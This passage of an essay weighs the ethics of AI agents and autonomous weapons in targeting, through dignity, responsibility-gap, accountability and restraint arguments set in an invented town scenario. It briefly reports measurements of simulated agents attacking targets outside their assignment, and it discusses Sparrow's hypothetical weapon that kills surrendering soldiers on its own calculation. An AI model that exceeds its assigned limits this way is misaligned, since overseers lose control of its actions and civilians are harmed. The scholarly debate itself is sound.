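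Cummings and Davidovic agree that a person who merely approves a machine's output adds little. Cummings concludes that armies should use machines that prove better than people, because insisting on human control would preserve human mistakes. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use language-model agents to fuse intelligence for lethal attacks, because the human judgment that current proposals require would be "window-dressing". They reach different conclusions because Cummings treats human control mainly as a way to reduce errors, while Davidovic starts from a requirement for human judgment that also serves other purposes, such as dignity and responsibility.

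Their practical advice differs less than their conclusions do. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic, so she recommends better testing, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. An army could follow both sets of advice for vehicle nominations by scoring the agent alone, the staff alone, and the agent with a reviewer against the same record. Much of intelligence fusion has no such record, so neither a certificate nor an officer's signature would show that errors are rare.

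## Dignity: whether it matters who or what decides to kill

Some people would require a human decision even if reviewers never caught a mistake. They argue from human dignity, and they see it as an advantage that their arguments would apply however good the technology became. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out that an argument based on danger to civilians implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as no civilians are harmed. It favors the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

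Suppose two army trucks carrying ammunition drive into the invented town on different nights, each with one soldier at the wheel. On the first night, an officer watches the footage, judges that the truck is a lawful target and orders a drone to destroy it. On the second, the agent selects the truck and fires the drone's missile itself. Both drivers die instantly and nobody else is harmed. The attacks are equivalent by any outcome-based standard, so anyone who uses this principle to argue that only the second driver was wronged must explain why without appealing to errors. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty doing so.

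### A right to human deliberation

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the question in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said when he presented it, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. In the report, he argued that a person must deliberate before taking a life, even in war, and must bear the moral cost of each death, and that machines can do neither because they "lack morality and mortality". If both claims are true, a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs that person, however accurate it is.

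The 2013 report left open whether the argument succeeds. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) concluded that it does. He holds that the rights to life and dignity forbid full autonomy even if machines clearly outperform people and could save many lives. But he would allow some autonomy in targeting if people keep meaningful control, and his argument concerns only attacks on people.

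The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heyns cites, makes the claim in legal terms. He finds in the law of war an implicit requirement that a human decide to use lethal force, and holds that armies cannot delegate this decision to an automated process. On his view, every death that results from a machine's decision is therefore arbitrary, and the right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Heyns explains that a killing in war is arbitrary if it breaks the law of war. The second attack in the equal-outcome case could have broken only this implicit requirement, so it was arbitrary only if the requirement exists. Anyone who accepts the deployment reading, under which a person only has to decide to use a tested system within set limits, will deny that it does.

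Heyns also compares killing with criminal trials. Legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, even though the verdict may well be right. The comparison helps to show that a correct result can still wrong someone. But a defendant who attends can answer the charge, whereas neither driver had a chance to speak.

A human decision does not guarantee deliberation either. If the officer had forty trucks to approve and only glanced at each, nobody deliberated about the first driver. If a commander instead spent a day studying the road before letting the agent hunt there for two hours, she would have thought hard about killing the drivers of army trucks, though not about this particular driver. Anyone who defends a strict version of the right has to explain why her deliberation isn't enough.

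### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's version, in *Robots and Respect*, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject". An attacker who asks whether a person is a civilian, and so has a right not to be attacked, acknowledges that person's humanity. This acknowledgment is a relation between two people. If the agent decides to attack the truck, it seems that no person decided whether the driver should live or die, so the relation is missing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes a similar argument by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who write that letting a machine "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of dignity.

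Sparrow doubts that this is enough. If the machine is not a moral agent, it may be only a tool, in which case the relation is between the driver and the officer who launched the drone. The more ability to make complex decisions a machine's defenders credit it with, the less it resembles a tool, but Sparrow does not base his argument on this.

Sparrow argues instead that what counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill expresses similar contempt. On this account, the officer who launches the drone does have a relation with the second driver, but a disrespectful one. He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like,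 but thinks it still justifies a treaty.

### Killing for the right reasons

*Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would still hold however much the technology improved. Their first premise is that killing rightly in war requires acting for the right reasons. They imagine one soldier who fights because he hates the enemy's race and another, a sociopath, who is unmoved by moral reasons. Even if both shoot only lawful targets, it seems wrong for an army to choose such soldiers deliberately. Their second premise is that a machine cannot act for reasons, because doing so requires something like a belief about what justifies the act. Deploying an AI agent would therefore resemble deploying the sociopath.

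The three philosophers hold that there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, but that this reason could be outweighed if machines were morally much better than soldiers. In the equal-outcome case nothing outweighs it, so the army should prefer the officer. If the agent made far fewer mistakes, they might choose the agent. A short reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, disputes their argument but describes it as an attempt to prove that deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible, which is more than they claim.

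The first premise is plausible for the two soldiers, but extending it to machines creates a dilemma. If the agent is a tool, the commander is the one who acts, and she may have excellent reasons for destroying ammunition trucks. Erich Riesen, who defends the development of autonomous weapons on the Blog of the APA, takes roughly this view, writing that the machines "inherit their goals from us". If the agent is more than a tool, its lack of reasons of its own is less obvious.

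The three also argued that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules for a machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that the picture of machines following set rules is out of date. That is true of language models, but it doesn't answer the argument about reasons, which concerns what a machine is rather than how people built it. Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have anything like beliefs.

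### Artillery, mines and cruise missiles

Armies have long killed people whom nobody sees. What distinguishes the weapons is how much a person settles in advance:

| Weapon | What a person decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | To destroy a particular building | Who is inside |
| Artillery | To shell a particular position | Who is there and whom the shells hit |
| Mine | To block a piece of ground | Who triggers it, when, and whether that person is a soldier |
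| Agent linked to a drone | To attack army trucks on a road | Which vehicles it attacks, and on what evidence |

Sparrow points out that an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know whom she will kill. Someone who lays a mine knows even less, because nothing has yet determined who its victim will be. If people who use these weapons can still respect their enemies, so can a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow adds that the comparison may instead make people more uncomfortable with mines.

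A defender of human deliberation can distinguish the agent from the first two weapons because someone looked at evidence about that building or position, but nobody did so for the second truck. This difference is real but shrinks as the commander narrows the mission. Shelling a trench for an hour can kill anyone there, including a cook or a soldier trying to surrender. An agent that attacks only army trucks on one road for an hour may be more selective, and its commander may have thought about the attack just as carefully.

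Mines are an easier case for the defender, who can simply condemn them. Heyns's report lists the machine's lack of morality among the reasons for banning landmines. But campaigners against mines objected mainly that civilians stepped on them, often long after a war had ended. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that their argument counts against this mine in a way it does not against an ordinary one, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They still think the improved mine is morally better in that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Even so, it is odd for respect to count at all in favour of the ordinary mine, which cannot tell a child from a soldier.

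Jenkins and Purves later rejected Sparrow's version in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, calling the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". A later article, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, raises the general problem that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a property that is shared by all autonomous weapons, absent from all other weapons, and always offensive to dignity.

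That demand is partly too strict, because an act can violate dignity without being the only kind that does. Poisoning prisoners and humiliating them can both violate it. Sharkey (2018) more modestly advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. She finds the concept ambiguous, as earlier critics such as Dieter Birnbacher had, and thinks other weapons offend dignity too. Anyone who does rely on dignity should be willing to say which uses of artillery the argument also rules out.

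### Flawed killers and the people a machine would save

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, also applies his objection about idealised soldiers to these arguments, including some critics' claim that only a person who can suffer and risk his own life may decide to kill. The officer who orders the attack on the first truck may be frightened, or may have stopped thinking of drivers as people months ago.

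This weakens the case for a rule that requires only that a human decide. People can still have a right to deliberation, even if armies often violate it. But if the driver is owed deliberation, the rule must also give the officer time, evidence and the freedom to refuse.

Defenders may reply that the officer could have considered the driver's life, whereas the agent could not. That possibility matters in practice if it sometimes leads an officer to spare someone, but then the outcome is different. In the equal-outcome case the officer went ahead, so defenders have to value the possibility for its own sake.

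The lives that a better system would save also matter. Riesen appeals to a principle of unnecessary risk, under which armies should not expose their own soldiers to lethal danger without good reason. Strawser had used this principle to justify remotely piloted drones. Similar reasoning applies to civilians. In the town, replacing the staff with the agent would spare 2 civilian vehicles in every 100 attacks. The people in those vehicles have dignity too, and an army that keeps the staff must be able to justify its choice to them.

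Defenders of absolute rules often answer that an army may not violate one person's rights to save another, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. The comparison is weak here because the surgeon's patient would otherwise live, whereas the drivers of the military trucks die whether a human or a machine decides. Letting a machine decide deprives the drivers only of a human decision, which is a smaller loss than the civilians' lives. Heyns nevertheless insists that if machines should not decide, nothing can justify letting them.

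Sparrow has a different reply to people who say that civilians would prefer the more accurate machine. He compares their argument to telling a town that it must accept the risk from robots or face the army's soldiers, and concludes that any consent would be coerced. He is right that such a preference cannot justify attacking the town, but if the army will attack anyway, the preference is still a good reason to choose the option that kills fewer civilians. Jenkins and Purves's reply likewise suggests that respect permits autonomous weapons where human soldiers could lawfully fight but would probably kill more civilians.

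### Agents that only advise

An agent that nominates trucks as targets for an officer to consider does not, strictly speaking, decide to kill anyone. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* holds that humans maintain respect for the people they attack to the extent that they still make the decision or act on the system's output. How far the dignity argument applies to such an agent therefore depends on what the officer does with its advice.

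Sparrow's test is the easiest to pass. If a missile officer with only coordinates can respect the people in a building, an officer with a nomination and a short summary can respect a driver. Heyns's version is harder to pass, because an officer who can't tell why the agent chose this truck has little to deliberate about. The right-reasons version is somewhere between the two in difficulty. An officer can attack for the right reason, that the truck carries ammunition, even if she learned this from an agent, just as soldiers regularly rely on scouts. But if her only reason is that the truck appeared on the list, she has no view about what justifies the attack.

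The dignity argument is weaker for intelligence fusion and planning, where much of the work concerns radar tracks, fuel and routes. If an agent merges two reports about a bridge and an officer bombs the bridge after studying the evidence, no machine has decided that anyone should die. Davidovic's worry about agents that select the evidence still applies, but only if the selection has left the officer without a real decision. The dignity argument therefore does not support keeping a person at every step of a plan.

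### Humanity and public conscience

The Martens clause may give these moral arguments a place in the law. In cases that treaties do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Additional Protocol I repeats the clause, which is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899.

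Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it means only that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. On a broad reading, which Heyns's report adopts, it prohibits weapons that offend public conscience. Heyns also links the principle of humanity to human decisions, warning that an army that removes humans from those decisions risks removing humanity as well. But "humanity" in the law of war usually means humane treatment, and a machine's attack can be as humane in its effects as a person's.

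Public conscience is the more promising phrase for Sparrow, because his argument already depends on widely shared feelings. But new evidence could weaken his case by showing that the revulsion has faded or was never widespread. Even strong public feeling may be a weak reason when following it would lead to more deaths. Closer to Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* suggests a position in between, that sending non-conscious systems to attack conscious beings undermines norms that matter to us but does not necessarily violate the victim's dignity. On that view, the wrong in the second attack has more to do with the society that launched it than with the driver.

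Governments differ on dignity too. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) reports that China's submissions to the GGE left the objection out. It also notes that violations would often be invisible in practice. Someone examining the two burnt-out trucks could not tell which one an officer had chosen. A person can be wronged without anyone knowing, but a hidden wrong is unlikely to stir the public conscience.

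### What nine publics think

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide recent evidence about public attitudes. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "completely":

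| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Advises during operations | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

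In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the system that kills without human intervention lowest. But that system's average fell below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues once incorrectly give the midpoint as 3.5.) Every other use averaged above 4 in all nine countries, including identifying targets for air strikes, which is close to what the town's agent does.

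Jungherr and colleagues also asked people whether they rejected lethal autonomy on principle, for example whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly were hardly less supportive of the six uses taken together. They were less supportive of the fully autonomous lethal system, but this association was about a quarter as strong as the one between supporting that system and believing that AI benefits society. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs such weapons because rivals are building them, but the survey data are not enough to confirm this.

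These results are consistent with the public caring about human control over killing. They are hard to reconcile with general revulsion at autonomous weapons, though average support can be above the midpoint even when a large minority strongly objects. The question's wording may also have raised support, since it described a defence system destroying "enemy units" on a battlefield and did not mention killing people in a town. The sample excludes Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, so it can't represent a worldwide public conscience.

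Respondents may have rated full autonomy low because they expected the autonomous system to make more mistakes, so the rating doesn't show that they care about dignity. Jungherr and colleagues note earlier research in which some opposition reflected moral conviction and some depended on expected results. A survey could separate these reasons by describing the two trucks, stating that the officer and the agent are equally accurate, and asking whether it matters which one decided. It could then make the agent more accurate and ask how many civilian deaths people would accept to keep the decision with the officer.

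## Accountability when the machine errs

Suppose the agent in the town mistakes a baker's van for an army truck, and a drone kills the baker and his son. If a staff officer had chosen the van as a target, the family could demand his reasons and a court could ask whether he had been careless. Some philosophers think nobody could answer for the agent's choice in this way, and that this is reason enough to forbid such weapons.

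### Sparrow's argument

People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither is responsible for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict it. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built an argument against autonomous weapons on this idea. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs as follows:

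1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. Nor can the commander who ordered its use.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody can answer for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, more practically, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them. He allows for accidents that are nobody's fault, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

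Programmers may be to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more a machine learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that the same applies to the autonomous weapons of 2007, but he thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the choice without determining it.

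Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires the capacity to suffer punishment, and no foreseeable weapon could have it. If one ever did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to fight in a soldier's place. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but cannot be held morally responsible for what they do.

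Agents that only advise raise a version of the same problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows aircraft labelled friend or foe by software. The pilot decides whether to shoot, but if the label is wrong, it is unclear whether he is responsible for the result. An officer who approves the agent's nominations is in much the same position.

### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept the comparison with child soldiers but draw the opposite conclusion from it. A warlord who arms children is plainly responsible for the killings they commit. Letting a learner drive alone is negligent even if the learner is nearly competent. An army that deploys a nearly competent weapon is likewise responsible for what the weapon does.

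They think a different gap does exist. Every engineered system ought to reach a certain degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But nobody is to blame if the cause is rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

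For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is good enough. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000, the regulator cannot judge it by one hallucinating patient and has to count cases among everyone who took it. Similarly, if the agent's licence permits 2 wrong nominations in 100, the baker's van may have been one of the 2, in which case nobody is to blame for his death. Simpson and Müller accept that it could be permissible to use robots that attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, provided that the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that the risk is as low as technology allows.

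It also matters who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller consider 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut this to 11 by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, which they find objectionable. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. They accept this one if no fairer policy is available, because nobody's risk goes up. They think good autonomous weapons would resemble the second policy, since one side's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less than before. But if all the agent's errors fall on 50 green lorries, as in the earlier example, their drivers' weekly risk rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 50. That is closer to the first policy, even though the agent makes fewer errors than the staff.

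Sparrow could reply that some families would still find nobody to blame. That is true, but an officer who studies the footage carefully and still mistakes the van for a truck is not to blame either. If all the staff's errors are honest, the staff cause twice as many deaths for which nobody is to blame per 100 attacks as the agent does. A rule against such deaths would therefore count against both.

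### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has enough control to be responsible. On his strict definition, she controls an outcome if it would happen whenever she gave the order in similar circumstances, and would not happen if she didn't. The commander who links the agent to a drone and sends it down the northern road controls whether people there are at risk of being hit, even though she doesn't control whether the drone hits the baker's van, since on a similar evening it might have hit another vehicle or none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random, and who is clearly responsible even though he doesn't control which captive dies.

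Unlike the killer, the commander means well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a dangerous rescue in which both the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she must still explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which does not always mean being to blame.

On this account, the commander only has to foresee that mistakes will happen, not predict each one, and she could do that from test results. Even a machine that ignores its orders, as in Sparrow's example, is less surprising now that the UK's AI Security Institute has measured how often agents in simulations attack targets outside their assignment.

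Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. His account also offers relatives less than Sparrow wants, because the commander can tell the baker's widow why she used the agent on that road but not why it chose that van. That seems a weak reason for a ban, though, since an artillery officer can't say much more about why a shell landed where it did. If answering for the risk is enough, accountability does not require a person to approve each attack.

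Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, holds that a weapon independent enough to relieve people of responsibility would have to be responsible itself. He argues that either the weapon's behaviour comes from the people who made and used it, in which case responsibility is an ordinary problem of collective action, or the weapon is a responsible agent with rights or interests of its own. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that in almost every case someone is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it.

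They are right that people remain involved, but collective action can also leave gaps in accountability. Suppose the developer's update made errors at dusk more likely, a tester skipped the dusk trials to save time, and a tired patrol wrongly reported army trucks on the road. Each contributed to the baker's death, but perhaps none did enough to deserve punishment. The army can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand who must check what.

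### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also agree beforehand to answer for everything the weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing would accept it in exchange for a prestigious office, even if the agreement were their only causal link to the killing. The baker's family would then know whom to hold responsible, and the official would have a strong reason to ask about errors at dusk before signing.

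Agreeing to take the blame for an AI agent's errors doesn't make an official guilty of them, just as a mother can't take on her son's guilt by offering to go to prison for him. An official who had no say in how the army used the agent would be a scapegoat. But the agreement can create duties to explain what happened, to stop the system, and to resign if it fails badly.

A stricter version would accept only volunteers who understand the system and know that it may do things nobody foresaw. Some philosophers accept this for non-lethal weapons but reject it for lethal ones, because the volunteer would be gambling with other people's lives. This objection is too broad. A commander who relies on artillery or on fallible staff also gambles with other people's lives, and the important question is whether the risk is justified.

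Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the moral burden of killing must stay with the humans who decide to use force. He adds that refusing to use AI may also leave a commander with dirty hands if the AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. So a general who keeps the human staff, who make 4 errors in 100, instead of using the AI should have to explain that choice too.

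### Compensation and withdrawal

Accountability can also mean making someone repair the harm and prevent more of it, whether or not anyone is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. It could not avoid this responsibility by saying that software chose the target. But the state is liable only if there was a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is one. Victims also often have no court to go to. The commission that held Eritrea liable for the bombing of Mekele existed only because Eritrea and Ethiopia had agreed to create it.

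The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts", modelled on the civil law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. It would hold states accountable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when nobody could be convicted because nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

No-fault compensation would go further and cover blameless errors. Simpson and Müller think a drug company may owe compensation to patients who suffer side effects, even if it was right to sell the drug. They also note that the law could require perfect reliability of autonomous weapons even if morality doesn't, and that the incentive might greatly reduce unjust deaths. Under a no-fault rule, the state would have to pay the baker's family even if the agent was within its permitted error rate.

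A rule that penalizes only machine errors can give a state a financial reason to keep the more dangerous option. Suppose a state must pay $100,000 for each civilian vehicle it attacks by mistake, and its army attacks 50 vehicles a week. If the rule covers only machine errors, the state pays an average of $100,000 a week when it uses the agent and nothing when it uses the staff, although the staff hit twice as many civilian vehicles. If the rule covers all errors, the state pays an average of $200,000 a week with the staff and $100,000 with the agent.

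A regulator can also withdraw a system whose measured error rate exceeds its limit. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100, and the army must suspend it if at least 10 of the 200 nominations in any four-week period prove wrong. If errors are independent, the faulty agent has about a 3 in 4 chance of suspension in the first period, while a sound one has less than a 1 in 100 chance. Lowering the trigger to 7 errors would suspend the faulty agent about 95% of the time, but would also suspend a sound one in about 1 period in 9. With either trigger, a faulty agent that runs for the full four weeks hits an average of 12 civilian vehicles. The army could reduce that harm by reviewing the count every day.

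Compensation and withdrawal support victims' families and give armies a reason to reduce errors, though a rich state may treat the payments as a running cost. Neither involves blaming or punishing anyone. If the developer had hidden bad test results, the baker's widow could reasonably object to a settlement that let him keep his job, so payment should not rule out prosecution. Both measures also depend on someone establishing that the victims were civilians, which the coalition at first failed to do for Basim Razzo's family.

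### When blame falls on the wrong person

The demand for someone to blame can cause injustice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve had stuck open but the control panel showed operators only that it had received the signal to close. A few case histories can show that blame shifts this way, but not how often.

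Sparrow saw a similar danger in punishing commanders for choices they did not control. Reviewers may be even more exposed to such punishment, because they have less power than commanders and their names are on the approvals.

Blaming the officer who approved the attack on the baker's van is fair only if she had evidence that could have revealed the mistake and enough time to examine it. She also needed to know the agent's weaknesses, such as its error rate of 1 in 5 at dusk, and to be free to refuse. Himmelreich limits his argument to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, and reviewers need a real choice too. If officers must justify every rejection to the commander but no approvals, the commander shares responsibility for what they approve.

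Suppose 10 of the 500 nominations on the officer's weekly list are wrong. She sees only the agent's summaries, which hide the cause of 6 of these errors, and she catches 3 of the other 4. The army attacks 7 civilian vehicles with her approval, but she could have saved only one of them by checking more carefully. Responsibility for the other 6 lies mainly with whoever decided that she would see only summaries.

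Simpson and Müller's bridge example suggests how to assign responsibility for the baker's death:

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The footage showed a bakery sign, and the officer had time to watch it but didn't | The officer |
| The commander used the agent at dusk, although its licence covered only daylight | The commander |
| The developer hid poor test results at dusk | The developer |
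| The licensing authority allowed use at dusk without asking for tests | The authority |
| Everyone took proper care, and the agent was within a justified error rate | Nobody is to blame, but the state should explain and pay |

The last row applies only if the permitted rate was justified. If the army could easily have halved the errors by showing officers the footage, whoever approved the summaries should answer for that. An inquiry can tell these cases apart only if the army has kept the footage, the test results, the agent's memory and a record of what the officer saw. If only the officer's signature survives, she is likely to take the blame whatever went wrong.

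## Restraint beyond what the law requires

Investigators of the baker's death would look for a mistake or a breach of the law. Nobody investigates when a soldier spares an enemy he could lawfully have killed. If a weapon attacked every lawful target it found and nothing else, its error rate would be zero, but this kind of restraint would disappear.

### Three people who held back

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The political philosopher Michael Walzer retells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with others about soldiers who would not shoot an enemy unaware of them. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025)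 quotes Walzer's observation that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill a man who is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette.

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, begins his 2018 book *Army of None* with a mission in Afghanistan. His team was hiding when a girl of five or six walked a long loop around them with two goats, glancing at them often. They later realised she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Drone Wars' *Book review* explains that the law allowed the soldiers to shoot her, because people who take part in hostilities are lawful targets at any age. The soldiers did not shoot, and Scharre recalls that nobody suggested it.

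In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five American missiles in flight. He was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors, but he reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's decision is often cited alongside the other two, but it supports a different claim. Orwell and Scharre's team knew what they were looking at and chose not to kill, whereas Petrov correctly doubted the evidence. A machine that rated a five-missile attack as implausible would have done as well, so an outcome-based standard can fully account for his case. The other two are harder for it to explain, because shooting would not have been an error in either case.

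### The law permits attacks but does not require them

Shany and Shereshevsky, two international lawyers, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. They still object to these weapons, because the law of war lets soldiers attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. In a shorter essay, they describe the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. The harm armies do is usually well below it, because people hold back out of pity, out of political calculation or for no clear reason. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would raise the harm to that ceiling.

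Suppose the staff in the town attack 50 vehicles in a week, 2 of them civilian, and let 10 army trucks go because the drivers are asleep in the cabs. An agent linked to a drone attacks all 58 army vehicles. If 2 in 100 of its nominations are wrong, it makes about 59 attacks in total, about 1 of them on a civilian vehicle. With one person in each vehicle, the staff kill 50 people and the agent kills 59. A standard that counts only unlawful harm favours the agent, but one that counts every death favours the staff, unless the 10 trucks they spared supply attacks that kill more people.

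Some of this restraint might already be a legal duty. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that would require attackers to use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. Under that rule, a soldier who could easily capture a man swimming in a river would not be allowed to shoot him. But important states rejected the guidance, and the prevailing view is that sparing the swimmer is optional.

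Shany and Shereshevsky also value the choice itself. They argue that while a person can still decline to fire, neither the attacker nor the target has to see the outcome as fixed, and they think this openness is part of human dignity. To them, it doesn't matter whether the person holds back out of compassion or on a whim. That makes the argument vulnerable, because a drone that randomly spared one in five lawful targets would also leave the outcome open. They concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they are less sure it would answer the point about choice, since its mercy would have been programmed in advance. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection.

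They do not extend the argument to software that only recommends targets. They consider it enough that an officer who usually defers to the agent is formally able to refuse. But Orwell held his fire because of something he saw. If the agent reports only "army truck, 98% likely", the officer cannot know that the driver is asleep. Officers could exercise such restraint in practice only if the agent reported details that don't affect whether the attack is lawful, or if they saw the footage themselves.

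### Discretion as a legal duty

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) makes the stronger claim that the law already requires armies to keep their decisions open to reconsideration. Lieblich presented the argument to government experts in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

Lieblich starts from the observation that most wars are now between a state and an armed group, often in a place with no accountable government to protect civilians. Because the attacking army decides the fate of the people there, he thinks it should follow the principles that bind public authorities at home. Those principles require an authority to consider each case on its facts and not commit itself to a decision in advance. He therefore reads the duty of "constant care" in Additional Protocol I as a duty to keep exercising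 discretion until the last moment before firing. A weapon that follows a program cannot exercise discretion, so on this reading it may not make the final decision to attack.

One reason for such a duty is respect for the individual. The other is that nobody can foresee every situation, so officials who can't adjust to new facts will make worse decisions in the long run. Lieblich accepts that a rigid rule may still give good results in a particular case.

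Lieblich answers several objections. Programmers use discretion when they build a weapon, but they do so long before the attack. The commander who deploys it probably can't predict its behaviour, and Lieblich thinks a weapon she could predict exactly would be too simple to comply with the law. Programming the weapon to stop in complex situations doesn't help either, because recognising that a situation is complex takes discretion. A bullet can't respond to new facts either, but it lands so soon that the facts hardly ever change first. A landmine can lie in place long enough for them to change, and he suggests that this may be what is wrong with landmines.

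His reply about the commander is too quick, because she may be able to predict that a weapon will attack only army trucks on an empty road without knowing which trucks will come. Lieblich doubts that such empty places are common in modern wars. He adds that even enemy soldiers may be owed some discretion, since an attacker must notice when one of them can no longer fight.

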